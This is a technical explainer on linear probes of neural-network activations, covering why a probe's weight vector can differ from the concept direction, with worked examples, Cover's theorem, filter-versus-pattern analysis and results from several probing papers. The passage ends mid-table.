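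On ten random points in 50 dimensions, Adam with a batch size of one settled on a different direction from full-batch Adam, closer to the Euclidean maximum-margin direction. According to Baek and colleagues, a simplified version of Adam with a batch size of one converges, on general data, to a direction that maximises a margin whose measure of length depends on the data. Plain stochastic gradient descent converges to the Euclidean maximum-margin direction at any batch size. Two researchers who both report "logistic regression trained with Adam" may therefore have found different planes because they used different batch sizes.

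AdamW, a common variant of Adam, shrinks the weights directly at each step instead of adding a penalty to the loss, so it may not minimise the penalised loss. Zhang and colleagues cite a result that any point where AdamW settles satisfies the optimality conditions of a problem with a limit on the largest weight.

### More dimensions than examples

Data are usually separable when activations have many dimensions. Suppose there are n points in d dimensions, with n no larger than d + 1, and the points are in general position, which means that no three lie on a line, no four lie on a plane, and so on. If each point is labeled +1 or −1, requiring w·x + b to equal the label at every point gives n linear equations in d + 1 unknowns. General position guarantees a solution for any choice of labels. A plane can therefore separate 1,000 such activations of 4,096 numbers each without error, even if the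 labels are random.

Thomas Cover's counting theorem of 1965 covers larger n. Append a 1 to each activation so that the plane passes through the origin of a space with k = d + 1 dimensions, and let C(n, k) be the number of labellings of n points that such a plane can separate. When another point arrives, each of these labellings extends to it in at least one way. It extends in both ways exactly when some separating plane passes through the new point, because a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Planes through a given point behave like planes in a space with one dimension fewer, so

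C(n + 1, k) = C(n, k) + C(n, k − 1)

Solving this recurrence and dividing by the 2ⁿ possible labellings shows that the share a plane can separate equals the chance of at most d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For four points in a plane, this is the chance of at most two heads in three tosses, or 7/8. If the points form a square, the two labellings out of 16 that fail are those that give one pair of opposite corners one label and the other pair the other label.

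With d = 4,096, all random labellings are separable up to 4,097 examples, and exactly half are at 8,194. The share drops abruptly, from about 98% at 8,000 examples to about 1% at 8,400. Real labels are easier to separate than random ones, so real data can remain separable with more examples. Gao and colleagues found an error-free plane in 152 of 168 combinations of layer and data set, and the number may be higher because some of their searches did not fully converge.

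A wide margin is not good evidence of a real concept either. Suppose 1,000 activations have 4,096 independent, normally distributed coordinates with variance 1, and the labels are random, so there is nothing to learn. The shortest w that scores every positive example exactly 1 and every negative example exactly −1 has a squared length of about n/(d − n) = 0.32. The maximum margin is therefore at least 1/‖w‖, or about 1.76.

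In *Designing and interpreting probes with control tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising. A control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can predict these labels only by recognising each word and remembering its label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 90% on the control task, most of its success may come from memorising words.

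The control works on held-out text because the same words recur there. A truth probe trained on 1,000 distinct statements with shuffled labels reaches 100% accuracy on those statements but only about 50% on new ones, so ordinary held-out accuracy exposes memorisation of single statements, but not of something that recurs, such as a city that appears in both sets. Gao and colleagues therefore repeated two of their tests, keeping all statements about the same city or subject in only one of the training, validation and test sets. Accuracy stayed high, at 99.4% for cities, but on a second factual data set their method's lead over a nonlinear competitor shrank from 1.9 percentage points to almost nothing.

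### When every example becomes a support vector

The maximum-margin direction normally depends on a few borderline examples, but in high enough dimension it can depend on every example. If every example is a support vector, the support vector machine's w is the shortest vector with w·x = +1 on positive examples and −1 on negative ones. That vector is also the minimum-norm solution of least squares regression on the labels, so the two methods give the same plane.

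Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu (2021), in *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features*, found that for independent normal coordinates with equal variance, this change occurs sharply around d = 2n ln n. With 1,000 examples, that is about 13,800 dimensions, well above the 4,096 of Llama-3.1-8B, which would be enough for only about 350 examples. Reblitz-Richardson's moral probes, with 64 training sentences and 2,048 dimensions, would be well inside the range if their activations met the theorem's assumptions.

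In that range the maximum-margin direction is also close to the difference of means. Random activations in very high dimension have similar lengths and are nearly at right angles to one another, so about the same weight on each gives it a score of 1. When the classes have equal size, the equally weighted sum of the z's points in the same direction as the difference of means. For normal coordinates and random labels, the cosine between the least squares solution and that sum is about √(1 − n/d), which is 0.96 at the threshold for 1,000 examples.

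The theorem assumes that the coordinates are independent, have a mean of zero and rarely take extreme values. It also assumes that the labels are fixed without reference to the activations, although Ardeshir and colleagues say that the result extends to labels given by a fixed plane. Coordinates may have different variances, but the guarantee then depends on an effective dimension, which is the total variance divided by the largest variance of any coordinate. If one coordinate accounts for 5% of the total variance, the effective dimension is at most 20, however many coordinates there are.

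Language-model activations are unlikely to satisfy these conditions. Gao and colleagues describe them as non-Gaussian and correlated, and a few coordinates can have much larger variances than the rest. Standardising each coordinate would equalise the variances but not remove the correlations, and standardising itself changes the direction. It is easy to check whether a particular probe depends on a few examples or on all of them by fitting a support vector machine to the same activations and counting the examples with a score of exactly 1.

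### Different samples give different directions

The sampling problem is clearest when probes share no training data. In an appendix to *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) compared ten logistic regression probes for toxic text, each trained with the same procedure on a separate set of 500 examples from the same source. The average cosine between the probes' weight vectors was 0.25, an angle of about 76 degrees, and the cosines for individual pairs ranged from about 0.17 to 0.33.

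Differences between the training samples explain the differences between the probes better than local minima do. The balance equation makes w a weighted sum of training activations, so each probe's direction includes accidental features of its own 500 texts. Wehner and Fritz partly attribute the differences to training runs that ended in different local minima, but that cannot be right for logistic regression, since its loss is convex and, with a quadratic penalty, has one minimum for each training set.

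A formula from Gao and colleagues helps interpret the cosine of 0.25 between probes. Suppose each probe's direction is the sum of a part that all the probes share and an error, and the errors of different probes are perpendicular. The cosine between two probes is then the square of each probe's cosine with the shared direction. A cosine of 0.25 would therefore mean that each probe has a cosine of 0.5 with the shared direction, an angle of 60 degrees. Averaging the ten unit vectors would cancel much of the error and raise the cosine with the shared direction to about 0.88. The shared direction may still differ from the direction of toxicity, because any bias common to all ten samples would remain in it.

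Probes at such large angles may still classify texts in nearly the same way, because the ordinary cosine treats every direction in activation space as equally important. If activations hardly vary along some direction, changing w along it hardly changes any score. The covariance-weighted cosine takes this into account. For two weight vectors u and v and a covariance matrix Σ, it is

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

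Here uᵀΣv is the covariance between the scores u·x and v·x, so the whole expression is the correlation between the two probes' scores.

Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 100 and 1. The probe directions u = (1, 2) and v = (1, −2) have an ordinary cosine of −0.6 (an angle of 127 degrees), but their covariance-weighted cosine is (100 − 4)/(100 + 4) = 0.92, so the two probes rank examples similarly. If the variances are instead 1 and 100, the directions (10, 1) and (10, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0.98, but their scores are uncorrelated.

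The result depends on the activations used to compute Σ. If they include both classes, any two accurate probes will have correlated scores because both separate the classes, so computing Σ within each class is a stricter test. Σ also changes with the kind of text or image, so two probes that agree on one data set may disagree on another. Wehner and Fritz compared their ten toxicity probes only by ordinary cosine, which doesn't show whether the probes disagreed about any texts.

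*Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (Willi, Mathys and Graber, 2026) applies the covariance-weighted measure to linear probes that use the internal representations of the image model CLIP to distinguish photographs from AI-generated images. The measure averaged 0.989 between probes trained on the same data with different random seeds, which means the seed had almost no effect on how they scored images. It was −0.207 between probes trained on two different collections of images, so changing the training collection produced a different classifier.

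## Reading the normal vector as a direction

The best argument for treating w as a direction is that it is the gradient of the probe's score. When coordinate k rises by one unit, w·x + b rises by w_k, so moving x along w raises the score faster than moving it the same distance any other way. To raise the score by δ, a change v must satisfy w·v = δ. Only the part of v that lies along w counts towards this product, and any other part makes v longer without raising the score. The smallest change is therefore

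v = δw/|w|²

For the probe with w = (3, 4), the shortest change that raises the score by 5 is 5 × (3, 4)/25 = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Changing only the second coordinate would take 1.25 units, and changing only the first would take 1.67.

### Why a linear readout suits a linear representation

Under the linear representation hypothesis, the presence of a concept adds a fixed vector a to the activation, so the probe's score rises by w·a whatever else the activation contains. A linear readout is then a natural way to detect the concept, both for researchers and for later layers, whose neurons also start by computing a weighted sum of their inputs.

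In one simple case, w even points exactly along a. Suppose the activations of each class follow a normal distribution with the same variance σ² in every direction, centred on μ₊ or μ₋. The logarithm of the density at x is −|x − μ|²/(2σ²) plus a constant. Subtracting the negative class's value from the positive one's cancels |x|² and leaves

log-odds = (μ₊ − μ₋)·x/σ² + constant

This is the logistic model with w = (μ₊ − μ₋)/σ². If the concept is the only difference between the classes, μ₊ − μ₋ equals a. When the scatter is larger in some directions than in others, the best readout generally no longer points along a.

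Researchers use "linear representation" for several different claims, three of which Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguish in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. The first is that the differences within matched pairs, such as "king" and "queen", share one direction. The second is that a linear probe can measure a concept. The third is that adding a vector can change a concept without changing others.

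The evidence that models represent concepts linearly varies by concept. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* lists many concepts for which researchers have found linear representations, including sentiment and truthfulness, but it also lists days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. Results also depend on how the researcher defines the concept. In a model trained on games of Othello, linear probes for black and white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%.

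### Weights and displacements

A weight vector turns an activation into a score, and a displacement describes how an activation moves. Both are lists of d numbers, but they respond differently to a change of units. If a length is recorded in centimetres instead of metres, a displacement is multiplied by 100, while a weight is divided by 100 because it is an amount of score per unit of length.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, state the general rule. If an invertible matrix A transforms every activation x into Ax, a displacement v becomes Av, but the weights must become A⁻ᵀw, the inverse transpose of A times w, to give every activation the same score as before. Multiplying the first coordinate by 10 in the earlier example gives:

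| | Original | First coordinate × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation x | (2, 1.5) | (20, 1.5) |
| Weights w | (3, 4) | (0.3, 4) |
| Displacement v | (0.6, 0.8) | (6, 0.8) |
| Score of x, with b = −10 | 2 | 2 |
| Rise in score from adding v | 5 | 5 |
| Angle between w and v | 0° | 78° |

The scores are the same in both columns, but w and v no longer point the same way. Someone who fitted the probe in the new units and moved activations along (0.3, 4) would change almost only the second coordinate. The smallest change is different because it depends on how distance is measured, so treating w as a displacement assumes a particular choice of lengths and angles.

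Yao and colleagues prove that no rule for converting weights into displacements works under every invertible A, except the useless one that converts everything to zero. Once lengths and angles are fixed, the usual conversion still works under rotations, and it works under a uniform change of scale if only the direction matters. For example, doubling every coordinate halves w and doubles v, so the ratio of their lengths changes by a factor of four, but their directions still agree.

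At some points in a transformer, the network's own coordinates are arbitrary, so angles measured in them can be arbitrary too. Attention, which moves information between tokens, compares a query vector and a key vector by their dot product. In ordinary dot-product attention, multiplying every query by an invertible matrix and every key by that matrix's inverse transpose leaves every dot product, and therefore the output, unchanged, but can change the angle between two keys. Yao and colleagues point out that this change does not affect the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output and from which many probes read. Angles there are better defined, but they are still facts about one trained set of weights. Yao and colleagues argue that researchers should check them across training runs before making broader claims.

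### Reading and reusing the weights

A weight's size depends on the scale of its coordinate, so a large weight does not necessarily mean that the neuron is important. In the rescaled example, the second weight is about 13 times the first, yet both coordinates contribute 6 to the score of x (0.3 × 20 and 4 × 1.5). Multiplying each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation gives a fairer comparison, because the product measures how much the score changes when that coordinate changes by one standard deviation.

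Standardising the activations before training puts all coordinates on the same scale. For each coordinate, the researcher subtracts the mean m_k and divides by the standard deviation s_k. If the probe then learns weights u_k and a bias c, its score is the sum of u_k(x_k − m_k)/s_k, plus c. Collecting the terms gives the equivalent probe for raw activations:

w_k = u_k/s_k and b = c − (u₁m₁/s₁ + … + u_d m_d/s_d)

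Moving a standardised activation by v_k moves the raw one by s_k v_k, so a displacement is multiplied by the standard deviation, whereas a weight is divided by it. If the standard deviations are 10 and 1 and the probe learns u = (1, 1), the raw weights are (0.1, 1). A researcher who treats u as a displacement in standardised space has to add (10, 1) to the raw activation, and this vector is 79 degrees from the raw weights. Adding (1, 1) to the raw activation would match neither.

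Standardising can also change the plane itself. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) prove in *Navigating Neural Space* that, in logistic regression without a penalty, multiplying a coordinate by γ divides its weight by γ and leaves the predictions unchanged. Their proof assumes that a best w exists, so it does not cover separable data. On separable data, gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin plane, which can change when coordinates are rescaled because the margin is a distance. A penalty on |w|² also makes the plane depend on the units.

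Multiplying the first coordinates of the six points from earlier by 10 changes the maximum-margin direction from 34 degrees to about 1 degree from the first axis, measured in the original units. The two nearest positive examples become (10, 2) and (30, −1), and the shortest w that gives both a score of at least 1 is (10, 2)/104. Converted back to the original units, it is (100, 2)/104. Only the units of the data have changed, and both planes separate the data without error.

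According to Pahde and colleagues, researchers often skip feature scaling when they use classifier weights as concept directions. In their experiments on medical images with artificially inserted concepts, scaling brought the weight vectors of support vector machines closer to the known concept directions.

### An inner product from the model's vocabulary

An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors that defines lengths and angles. The dot product is one example. Any symmetric matrix M also gives an inner product, uᵀMv, if uᵀMu is positive for every nonzero u. Park and colleagues look for an inner product that converts weights into displacements at the last layer of a language model, where the model already contains weights for some concepts.

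The model has an unembedding vector γ(y) for every token y in its vocabulary. The probability that y is the next token is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)), where λ is the final activation. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are therefore λ·(γ("queen") − γ("king")), so the difference between the two unembedding vectors acts as a weight vector for gender. If "woman" minus "man" and similar pairs point the same way, their common direction g is a readout for the whole concept of gender.

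Multiplying every γ by A and every λ by A⁻ᵀ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The training objective depends only on those probabilities, so it doesn't favor the ordinary dot product over other inner products. Park and colleagues therefore add a criterion for choosing one. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other, as gender and language can in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". A causal inner product makes the directions g₁ and g₂ of any two causally separable concepts perpendicular, so that g₁ᵀMg₂ = 0.

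This condition makes Mg₁ a suitable displacement for the first concept. Adding it to λ raises the readout of the first concept by g₁ᵀMg₁, which is positive, and leaves the readout of the second unchanged, because g₂ᵀMg₁ is zero.

To find M, Park and colleagues assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing the value of one concept gives little information about a separable concept. For example, knowing that a word is French hardly helps in guessing its gender. This assumption narrows M to a family with d free parameters, one for each dimension. They have no principle for choosing within the family, so they take the simplest member, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, word pairs for 26 of 27 concepts shared a direction. Adding the converted gender vector after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely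 next word, and with the largest step "king" dropped out of the top five.

Finding perpendicular directions is weak evidence for this choice of M. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* shows that the same transformation makes almost everything nearly perpendicular, including categories filled with random words and words for joy and sadness, which should point in opposite directions. Random, untrained unembedding vectors also became nearly perpendicular. The method also works only for concepts that pairs of single tokens can express, which excludes sycophancy and truthfulness. The theory does not apply to intermediate layers, which most probes read.

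### When the two vectors coincide

Even with lengths and angles fixed, the vector that represents a concept can differ from the vector used to read its value. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, illustrate this with two features, "cat" and "happy". If each unit of "cat" adds (1, 0) to the activation and each unit of "happy" adds (1, 1), a text with a cat value of 1 and a happy value of 0.5 has the activation (1.5, 0.5). The probe (1, −1) recovers the cat value exactly, because it is perpendicular to the vector for "happy", and the probe (0, 1) recovers the happy value. The cat probe is 45 degrees from the vector that "cat" adds.

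Each probe must be perpendicular to the other features' representation vectors, but it doesn't have to be parallel to its own feature's. Garg and colleagues use this freedom to build an extreme case from many nearly perpendicular unit vectors, p, q, c₁, c₂ and so on. They give feature i the representation vector cᵢ + 3p and the probe vector cᵢ + 3q. Each probe still responds with about 1 to its own feature and about 0 to any other. Yet the cosine between a feature's two vectors is only about 0.1, while the representation vectors of any two features have a cosine of about 0.9.

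If a probe vector r recovers its feature exactly, r·a = 1, so the lengths of r and a determine the angle between them, whose cosine is 1/(|r||a|). For "cat", the lengths are √2 and 1, so the cosine is 0.71. Garg and colleagues show that a feature's two vectors coincide in the limit where all lengths are at most 1 and the recovery error goes to zero. In that limit, the vectors of different features are also perpendicular to one another. The length of a logistic regression weight vector can't be used to check this, because it depends on the penalty and the training time, and because the probe's score is a log-odds, not the feature's value.

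The same distinction arises in sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to express each activation as a sum of a few vectors. Their encoder weights read features and their decoder weights write them. Garg and colleagues say that researchers have been unsure which set of weights contains the "true" feature directions, and they answer that a feature has both a reading direction and a writing direction.

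### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) made the normal vector a standard tool in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To find the direction for "striped" in an image classifier, they collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, record the activations for both sets at one layer, and train a linear classifier to separate them. The concept activation vector, v, is the unit vector perpendicular to the linear classifier's plane.

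They then measure how the network's score for a class, such as "zebra", responds to a small step along v. For an image with activation x, the sensitivity is

S = ∇h(x)·v

where h is the class score as a function of the activation and ∇h is its gradient. The final score, called TCAV, is the share of zebra images for which S is positive. It ignores how large S is. Because any set of pictures produces some vector, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with new random pictures, and accept the concept only if the average score differs significantly from 0.5. The method found the expected links between stripes and zebras and between red and fire engines.

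The gradient ∇h is a set of weights, so its product with a displacement does not depend on the units of the coordinates, but its product with another set of weights does. Suppose ∇h = (2, −1) and the classifier has w = (3, 4), so that their product, the sensitivity, is 2. Multiplying the first coordinate by 10, and adjusting the next layer to keep the network's output the same, changes ∇h to (0.2, −1) and w to (0.3, 4). The product is now −3.94. If all the zebra images had this gradient, the TCAV score would fall from 1 to 0 even though the network still computes the same function. Repeating the test with new random pictures would not reveal the problem, because every run uses the same units.

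Researchers still use the normal vector as a displacement. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) trained logistic regression probes with a quadratic penalty to separate joy from anger in LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. While the model answered the prompt "Write one sentence," they added the weight vectors, scaled to length one, to the activations at the three layers where probe accuracy had risen most from the layer before. They reasoned that an accurate probe has found a direction along which the two emotions differ.

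Three people who did not know the conditions rated the emotional tone of the sentences from 1 to 10. The average was 7.88 for steering directly towards joy and 1.07 for steering directly towards anger, although the angry sentences were barely coherent. Moving along w therefore changed the tone, but w may not be the vector the model itself adds for joy. Choi and Weber did not compare w with the difference of means, and a step at 60 degrees to the model's own vector would still move half its length along that vector.

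## How correlated features turn the direction away from the concept

A probe's weight vector w can point in a different direction from the concept even with correct labels, unlimited data and no penalty on the weights. This happens when the activations contain a distractor, which is other variation that lies partly along the concept's direction. Suppose a text's topic moves the activations partly in the same direction as its truth does. The probe then separates true from false texts more accurately if w turns away from the topic's direction, even when topic and truth are statistically independent.

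### Two classes with the same scatter

Suppose the activations of each class follow a normal distribution centred on μ₊ or μ₋, and that both classes have the same covariance matrix B. The previous section's calculation for equal variances carries over, with (x − μ)ᵀB⁻¹(x − μ) in place of |x − μ|²/σ². The term xᵀB⁻¹x cancels, and with Δ = μ₊ − μ₋ this leaves

log-odds = ΔᵀB⁻¹x + constant

This is the logistic model with w = B⁻¹Δ. With unlimited data, a logistic probe learns this w, because the average log loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, and here the probe can match them exactly. Normal distributions always overlap, so no plane fully separates the classes. As a result, w stays finite and there is no maximum-margin plane. Linear discriminant analysis, which Ronald Fisher published in 1936, computes the same direction directly from the class averages and the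 covariance.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) derives the result through a change of coordinates called whitening. Multiplying every activation by B^(−1/2) makes the scatter equal in all directions. The best weights then point along the difference of means, which has become B^(−1/2)Δ. Converting these weights back to the original coordinates multiplies them by B^(−1/2) again, which gives B⁻¹Δ. Unless the original scatter was equal in all directions, B⁻¹ shrinks the parts of Δ that lie in directions of large scatter relative to the rest, so w generally points in a different direction from Δ.

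### A distractor that overlaps with the concept

Suppose that a concept moves activations along the first of two axes, so that the class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). A distractor adds t(0.6, 0.8), where t has a mean of zero, a variance of 4 and no relation to the label. Each coordinate also has independent noise with variance 1. The shared covariance is then

B = [[2.44, 1.92], [1.92, 3.56]]

The determinant of B is 5, and with Δ = (2, 0) the weights are B⁻¹Δ = (1.424, −0.768). They point 28 degrees away from the concept's direction. More data would not reduce this angle, because these are already the weights for unlimited data.

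The second coordinate has the same distribution in both classes, so by itself it carries no information about the label. Its weight is still more than half the size of the first coordinate's weight, because it helps to estimate the distractor. For the activation (0.2, 1.6), the second coordinate suggests that t is about 2, which would have added 1.2 to the first coordinate. Without the distractor, the first coordinate would be about −1. The probe corrects for this by subtracting a multiple of the second coordinate, and gives the positive class a probability of only 28% even though the first coordinate is positive.

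Turning w reduces the distance between the classes along it, but reduces the scatter more. Along the first axis, the class means lie 1 unit either side of the plane and the variance within each class is 2.44. Along w, the means lie 0.88 units from the plane and the variance is 1.09. The probe is therefore about 80% accurate, compared with 74% for a classifier that uses the difference of means. The stronger the distractor, the more the turn is worth:

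| Variance of the distractor | Angle of w from the concept | Accuracy along w | Accuracy along the difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 84% | 84% |
| 1 | 16° | 82% | 80% |
| 4 | 28° | 80% | 74% |
| 25 | 35° | 79% | 62% |
| 100 | 36° | 79% | 57% |

The angle approaches 37 degrees. At that angle, w is perpendicular to the distractor, so the score does not depend on t. The angle also approaches 37 degrees if the distractor keeps its variance of 4 and the independent noise shrinks to zero, but accuracy then rises to 100%. The "cat" probe in the previous section was perpendicular to the "happy" vector for the same reason.

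A distractor turns w only if it is neither perpendicular nor parallel to the concept direction, (1, 0). If it were perpendicular, along (0, 1), the second coordinate would contain no information about the error in the first and would get no weight. A parallel distractor would make the classes harder to separate, but w would not turn, because no other coordinate could help remove the distractor.

### The same turn in separable data

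Marks and Tegmark made this argument for language models in the separable case, where logistic regression converges to the maximum-margin plane. They consider a model that represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not perpendicular to it. When the statements vary in both, the maximum-margin plane tilts to reduce interference from the unrelated feature, so its normal is not the truth direction.

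If the two-dimensional example has no independent noise and t ranges evenly between −T and T, each class fills a line segment parallel to (0.6, 0.8), and the maximum-margin plane lies midway between the two segments. If T is 0.6 or more, the shortest line between the segments is perpendicular to both, so w tilts by the full 37 degrees and the margin is 0.8. With T = 0.3, the shortest line joins two end points and the tilt is 16 degrees. In the separable case, the tilt therefore depends on the most extreme values of the distractor, not on its variance. The difference of means stays on the first axis for every T, but it no longer separates the classes without error once T exceeds about 1.67.

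Marks and Tegmark take the difference of means as their candidate for the truth direction. To classify new statements from the same data set, they multiply it by the inverse of the within-class covariance, which gives the discriminant direction B⁻¹Δ. For statements from other data sets, they use the difference of means alone, since the covariance may be different.

### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists ran into this problem earlier, when they began to interpret classifier weights as maps of brain activity. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes a filter from a pattern. A filter is a set of weights that extracts a signal from the measurements. A pattern describes how strongly, and with which sign, the signal appears in each measurement. A probe's w is a filter, but finding where a signal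 is located, or which way the activations move with a concept, requires the pattern.

In their simplest example, one sensor records the signal plus a heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1), even though the second sensor contains no signal. In another example, the classes differ only in the first measurement, yet the best weights are proportional to (1, 2), which is 63 degrees from the pattern, (1, 0). A surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

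A small weight can also mislead, because the concept may still change that coordinate. In the example with B, suppose the concept also raised the second coordinate, so that Δ was (2, 1.57) instead of (2, 0). The second weight would then be almost exactly zero. If the concept raised the coordinate by less, the weight would be negative.

Haufe and colleagues give a formula for recovering the pattern from the filter. Write s = w·x for the probe's score, without the bias, and Σ for the covariance of all the activations, with both classes together. To find out how each coordinate moves with the score, fit a separate regression of that coordinate on s. The slope for coordinate k is the covariance of x_k with s, divided by the variance of s. The covariances for all the coordinates together form the vector Σw, so the pattern is

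a = Σw/(wᵀΣw)

The pattern a has the same direction as the covariance matrix of the features times the weights. Haufe and colleagues prove that a is the only vector for which the remainder x − as is uncorrelated with the score s, where x is centred on its mean.

In the two-dimensional example, Σ includes both the gap between the classes and the scatter within them. With classes of equal size, Σ equals B + ΔΔᵀ/4, or [[3.44, 1.92], [1.92, 3.56]]. Multiplying Σ by (3.56, −1.92) gives (8.56, 0), which points exactly along the concept. Using B instead gives (5, 0), the same direction. This works for any discriminant direction B⁻¹Δ, since multiplying it by B gives Δ.

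The pattern of a linear discriminant is therefore the difference of means. Haufe and colleagues point out that the same holds for any least squares classifier, so computing the weights and then the pattern adds no information beyond the class averages. For logistic regression the equality is only approximate, and a penalty can make it fail. A strong quadratic penalty turns w towards the difference of means, as an earlier section showed, and multiplying by the covariance then overcorrects. In the example, Σ times (2, 0) is proportional to (3.44, 1.92), which lies 29 degrees from the concept on the distractor's side. With a heavily penalised probe it is safer to compute the difference of means directly.

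Filter and pattern point the same way when w is an eigenvector of Σ, so that multiplying w by Σ changes only its length. This holds for every concept only if the activations vary equally in all directions. Haufe and colleagues state the condition as uncorrelated measurements, which is slightly too weak. If the coordinates are uncorrelated but have different variances, each weight is the pattern's entry divided by that coordinate's variance. The filter and pattern then have the same zeros and signs, but their directions can still differ.

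Shuffling each coordinate separately within each class shows how much the correlations matter, because it removes the within-class correlations but leaves the class means unchanged. In the example, the within-class covariance becomes diagonal, with entries 2.44 and 3.56, and training a probe on the shuffled data gives a direction exactly along the concept.

### Measured angles between filters and patterns

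Haufe and colleagues tested the formula on simulated recordings with a known true pattern. They arranged 64 channels in a square grid. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a much stronger distractor appeared in the upper left and upper right. They generated 100 data sets of 1,000 samples, each with a different noise covariance, and trained logistic regression on each.

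| Vector compared with the true pattern | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights, penalty on absolute values | 0.65 |
| Weights, quadratic penalty | 0.76 |
| Patterns recovered from the weights | 0.96–0.99 |
| Covariance of each channel with the label | 0.96–0.99 |
| Correlation of each channel with the label | 0.87 |

Every version of the weights was large in the upper right corner, which contained no signal. These weights were also very similar across data sets, so a significance test would have found them significant. Finding the same large weight in repeated experiments therefore doesn't prove that the coordinate carries the concept. Dividing each channel's covariance by its standard deviation, as in the last row, reduces the values where the distractor is strong. In this simulation, that hid much of the signal in the upper left.

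The quadratic penalty helped, as expected if it turned w towards the difference of means. But Haufe and colleagues advise against relying on penalties for interpretation, because a simple-looking filter can correspond to a complicated pattern and vice versa.

Nobody knows the true direction in a trained network in advance, but researchers can insert a concept into an input and record how the activations change. Pahde and colleagues did this by adding timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightening X-rays of children's hands, and changing body parts of computer-generated birds. For each image, they subtracted the activation without the concept from the activation with it and took the difference as the true direction. They compared that direction with the weight vector of a support vector machine and with the pattern, which for two classes is the difference of means.

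The pattern was closer to the true direction than the support vector machine's weights were, at all 13 convolutional layers of the image network VGG16 and for all three data sets. The support vector machine was better at separating images with the concept from images without it. Standardising the activations brought the weights closer to the true direction, but the pattern was still closer. For the timestamps, the largest entries of the pattern belonged to neurons that responded to the timestamps, while many of the largest weights belonged to neurons that responded to something else.

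The choice between the filter and the pattern also affects the concept sensitivity tests of the previous section. Pahde and colleagues built a two-dimensional classifier with weights (1, −1) and a concept that moves activations along (1, 1). Moving along (1, 1) doesn't change the classifier's output, so the sensitivity to the concept should be zero. With the pattern, it was zero at every distractor angle. With the filter, it rose and fell as they rotated the distractor, so a researcher could have reported that the classifier uses a concept that has no effect on its output.

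The opposite error appeared with the synthetic birds. Only one body part identified each species, so the networks had to rely on that part. For two networks, VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the pattern gave the highest possible sensitivity score and the filters gave lower ones. For ResNet18, both gave the highest score.

### One hundred and fifty probes on language models

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) reports the largest comparison on language models. Mehrafarin and Konstas gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B questions from 25 reasoning tasks, telling them in one run to reason step by step and in another to give only the answer. They copied single activations from the first run into the second, and labelled an activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly. For each model and task, they trained logistic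 regression probes at three layers to tell recovering activations from the rest, 150 probes in all. At the main layer, the average AUROC was 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen.

Mehrafarin and Konstas converted each probe's weights back to the raw coordinates and multiplied them by the covariance to get the probe's pattern. The median cosine between the weights and the pattern was 0.30 for Llama (about 73 degrees) and 0.23 for Qwen (about 77 degrees). The median cosine between the pattern and the difference of means was 0.99 for both models.

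They also measured how much each vector changed with the training questions. They divided each task's questions into five parts and trained five versions of each probe, leaving out a different part each time. For each probe, they recorded the lowest cosine between any two versions. The median was 0.82 for Llama's weight vectors and 0.84 for Qwen's, but 0.99 for both the patterns and the differences of means. Any two versions shared three quarters of their training questions, so weights trained on separate questions would probably agree less.

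For a least squares probe, the pattern and the difference of means are equal by algebra, and for a penalised logistic probe they are close, so the cosine of 0.99 between them is not independent evidence that either vector is the right one. Multiplying the weights by the covariance also magnifies the directions in which activations vary most, and a few of these can dominate the pattern and make it look stable. The large angles between weights and patterns are more informative, because they don't follow from an algebraic identity. They show that activations at these layers vary much more in some directions than in others, which has a large effect on w. Part of the angle may come from sampling error rather than correlated features, since activations from the same chain of reasoning resemble one another and there are fewer independent examples than activations.

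### From Fisher's discriminant to principal components

The filter and the pattern are two members of a larger family. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, describe it with two properties of a unit vector v. One is R², the squared correlation between the score v·x and the label. The other is V = vᵀΣv, the variance of the activations along v. They look for the direction that maximises

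R² × V^γ

where γ sets how much variance counts. With γ = 0 only the correlation matters, and the result is Fisher's discriminant. As γ grows without limit only the variance matters, and the result is the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most, whatever the label.

The difference of means is the case γ = 1. With equal classes, the covariance between the score and the label (coded as +1 and −1) is v·Δ/2, so R² is (v·Δ)²/(4V). Multiplying by V leaves (v·Δ)²/4, which is largest when v points along Δ. In the two-dimensional example, the three directions have these properties:

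| Direction | γ | Angle from the concept | Variance V | R² | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
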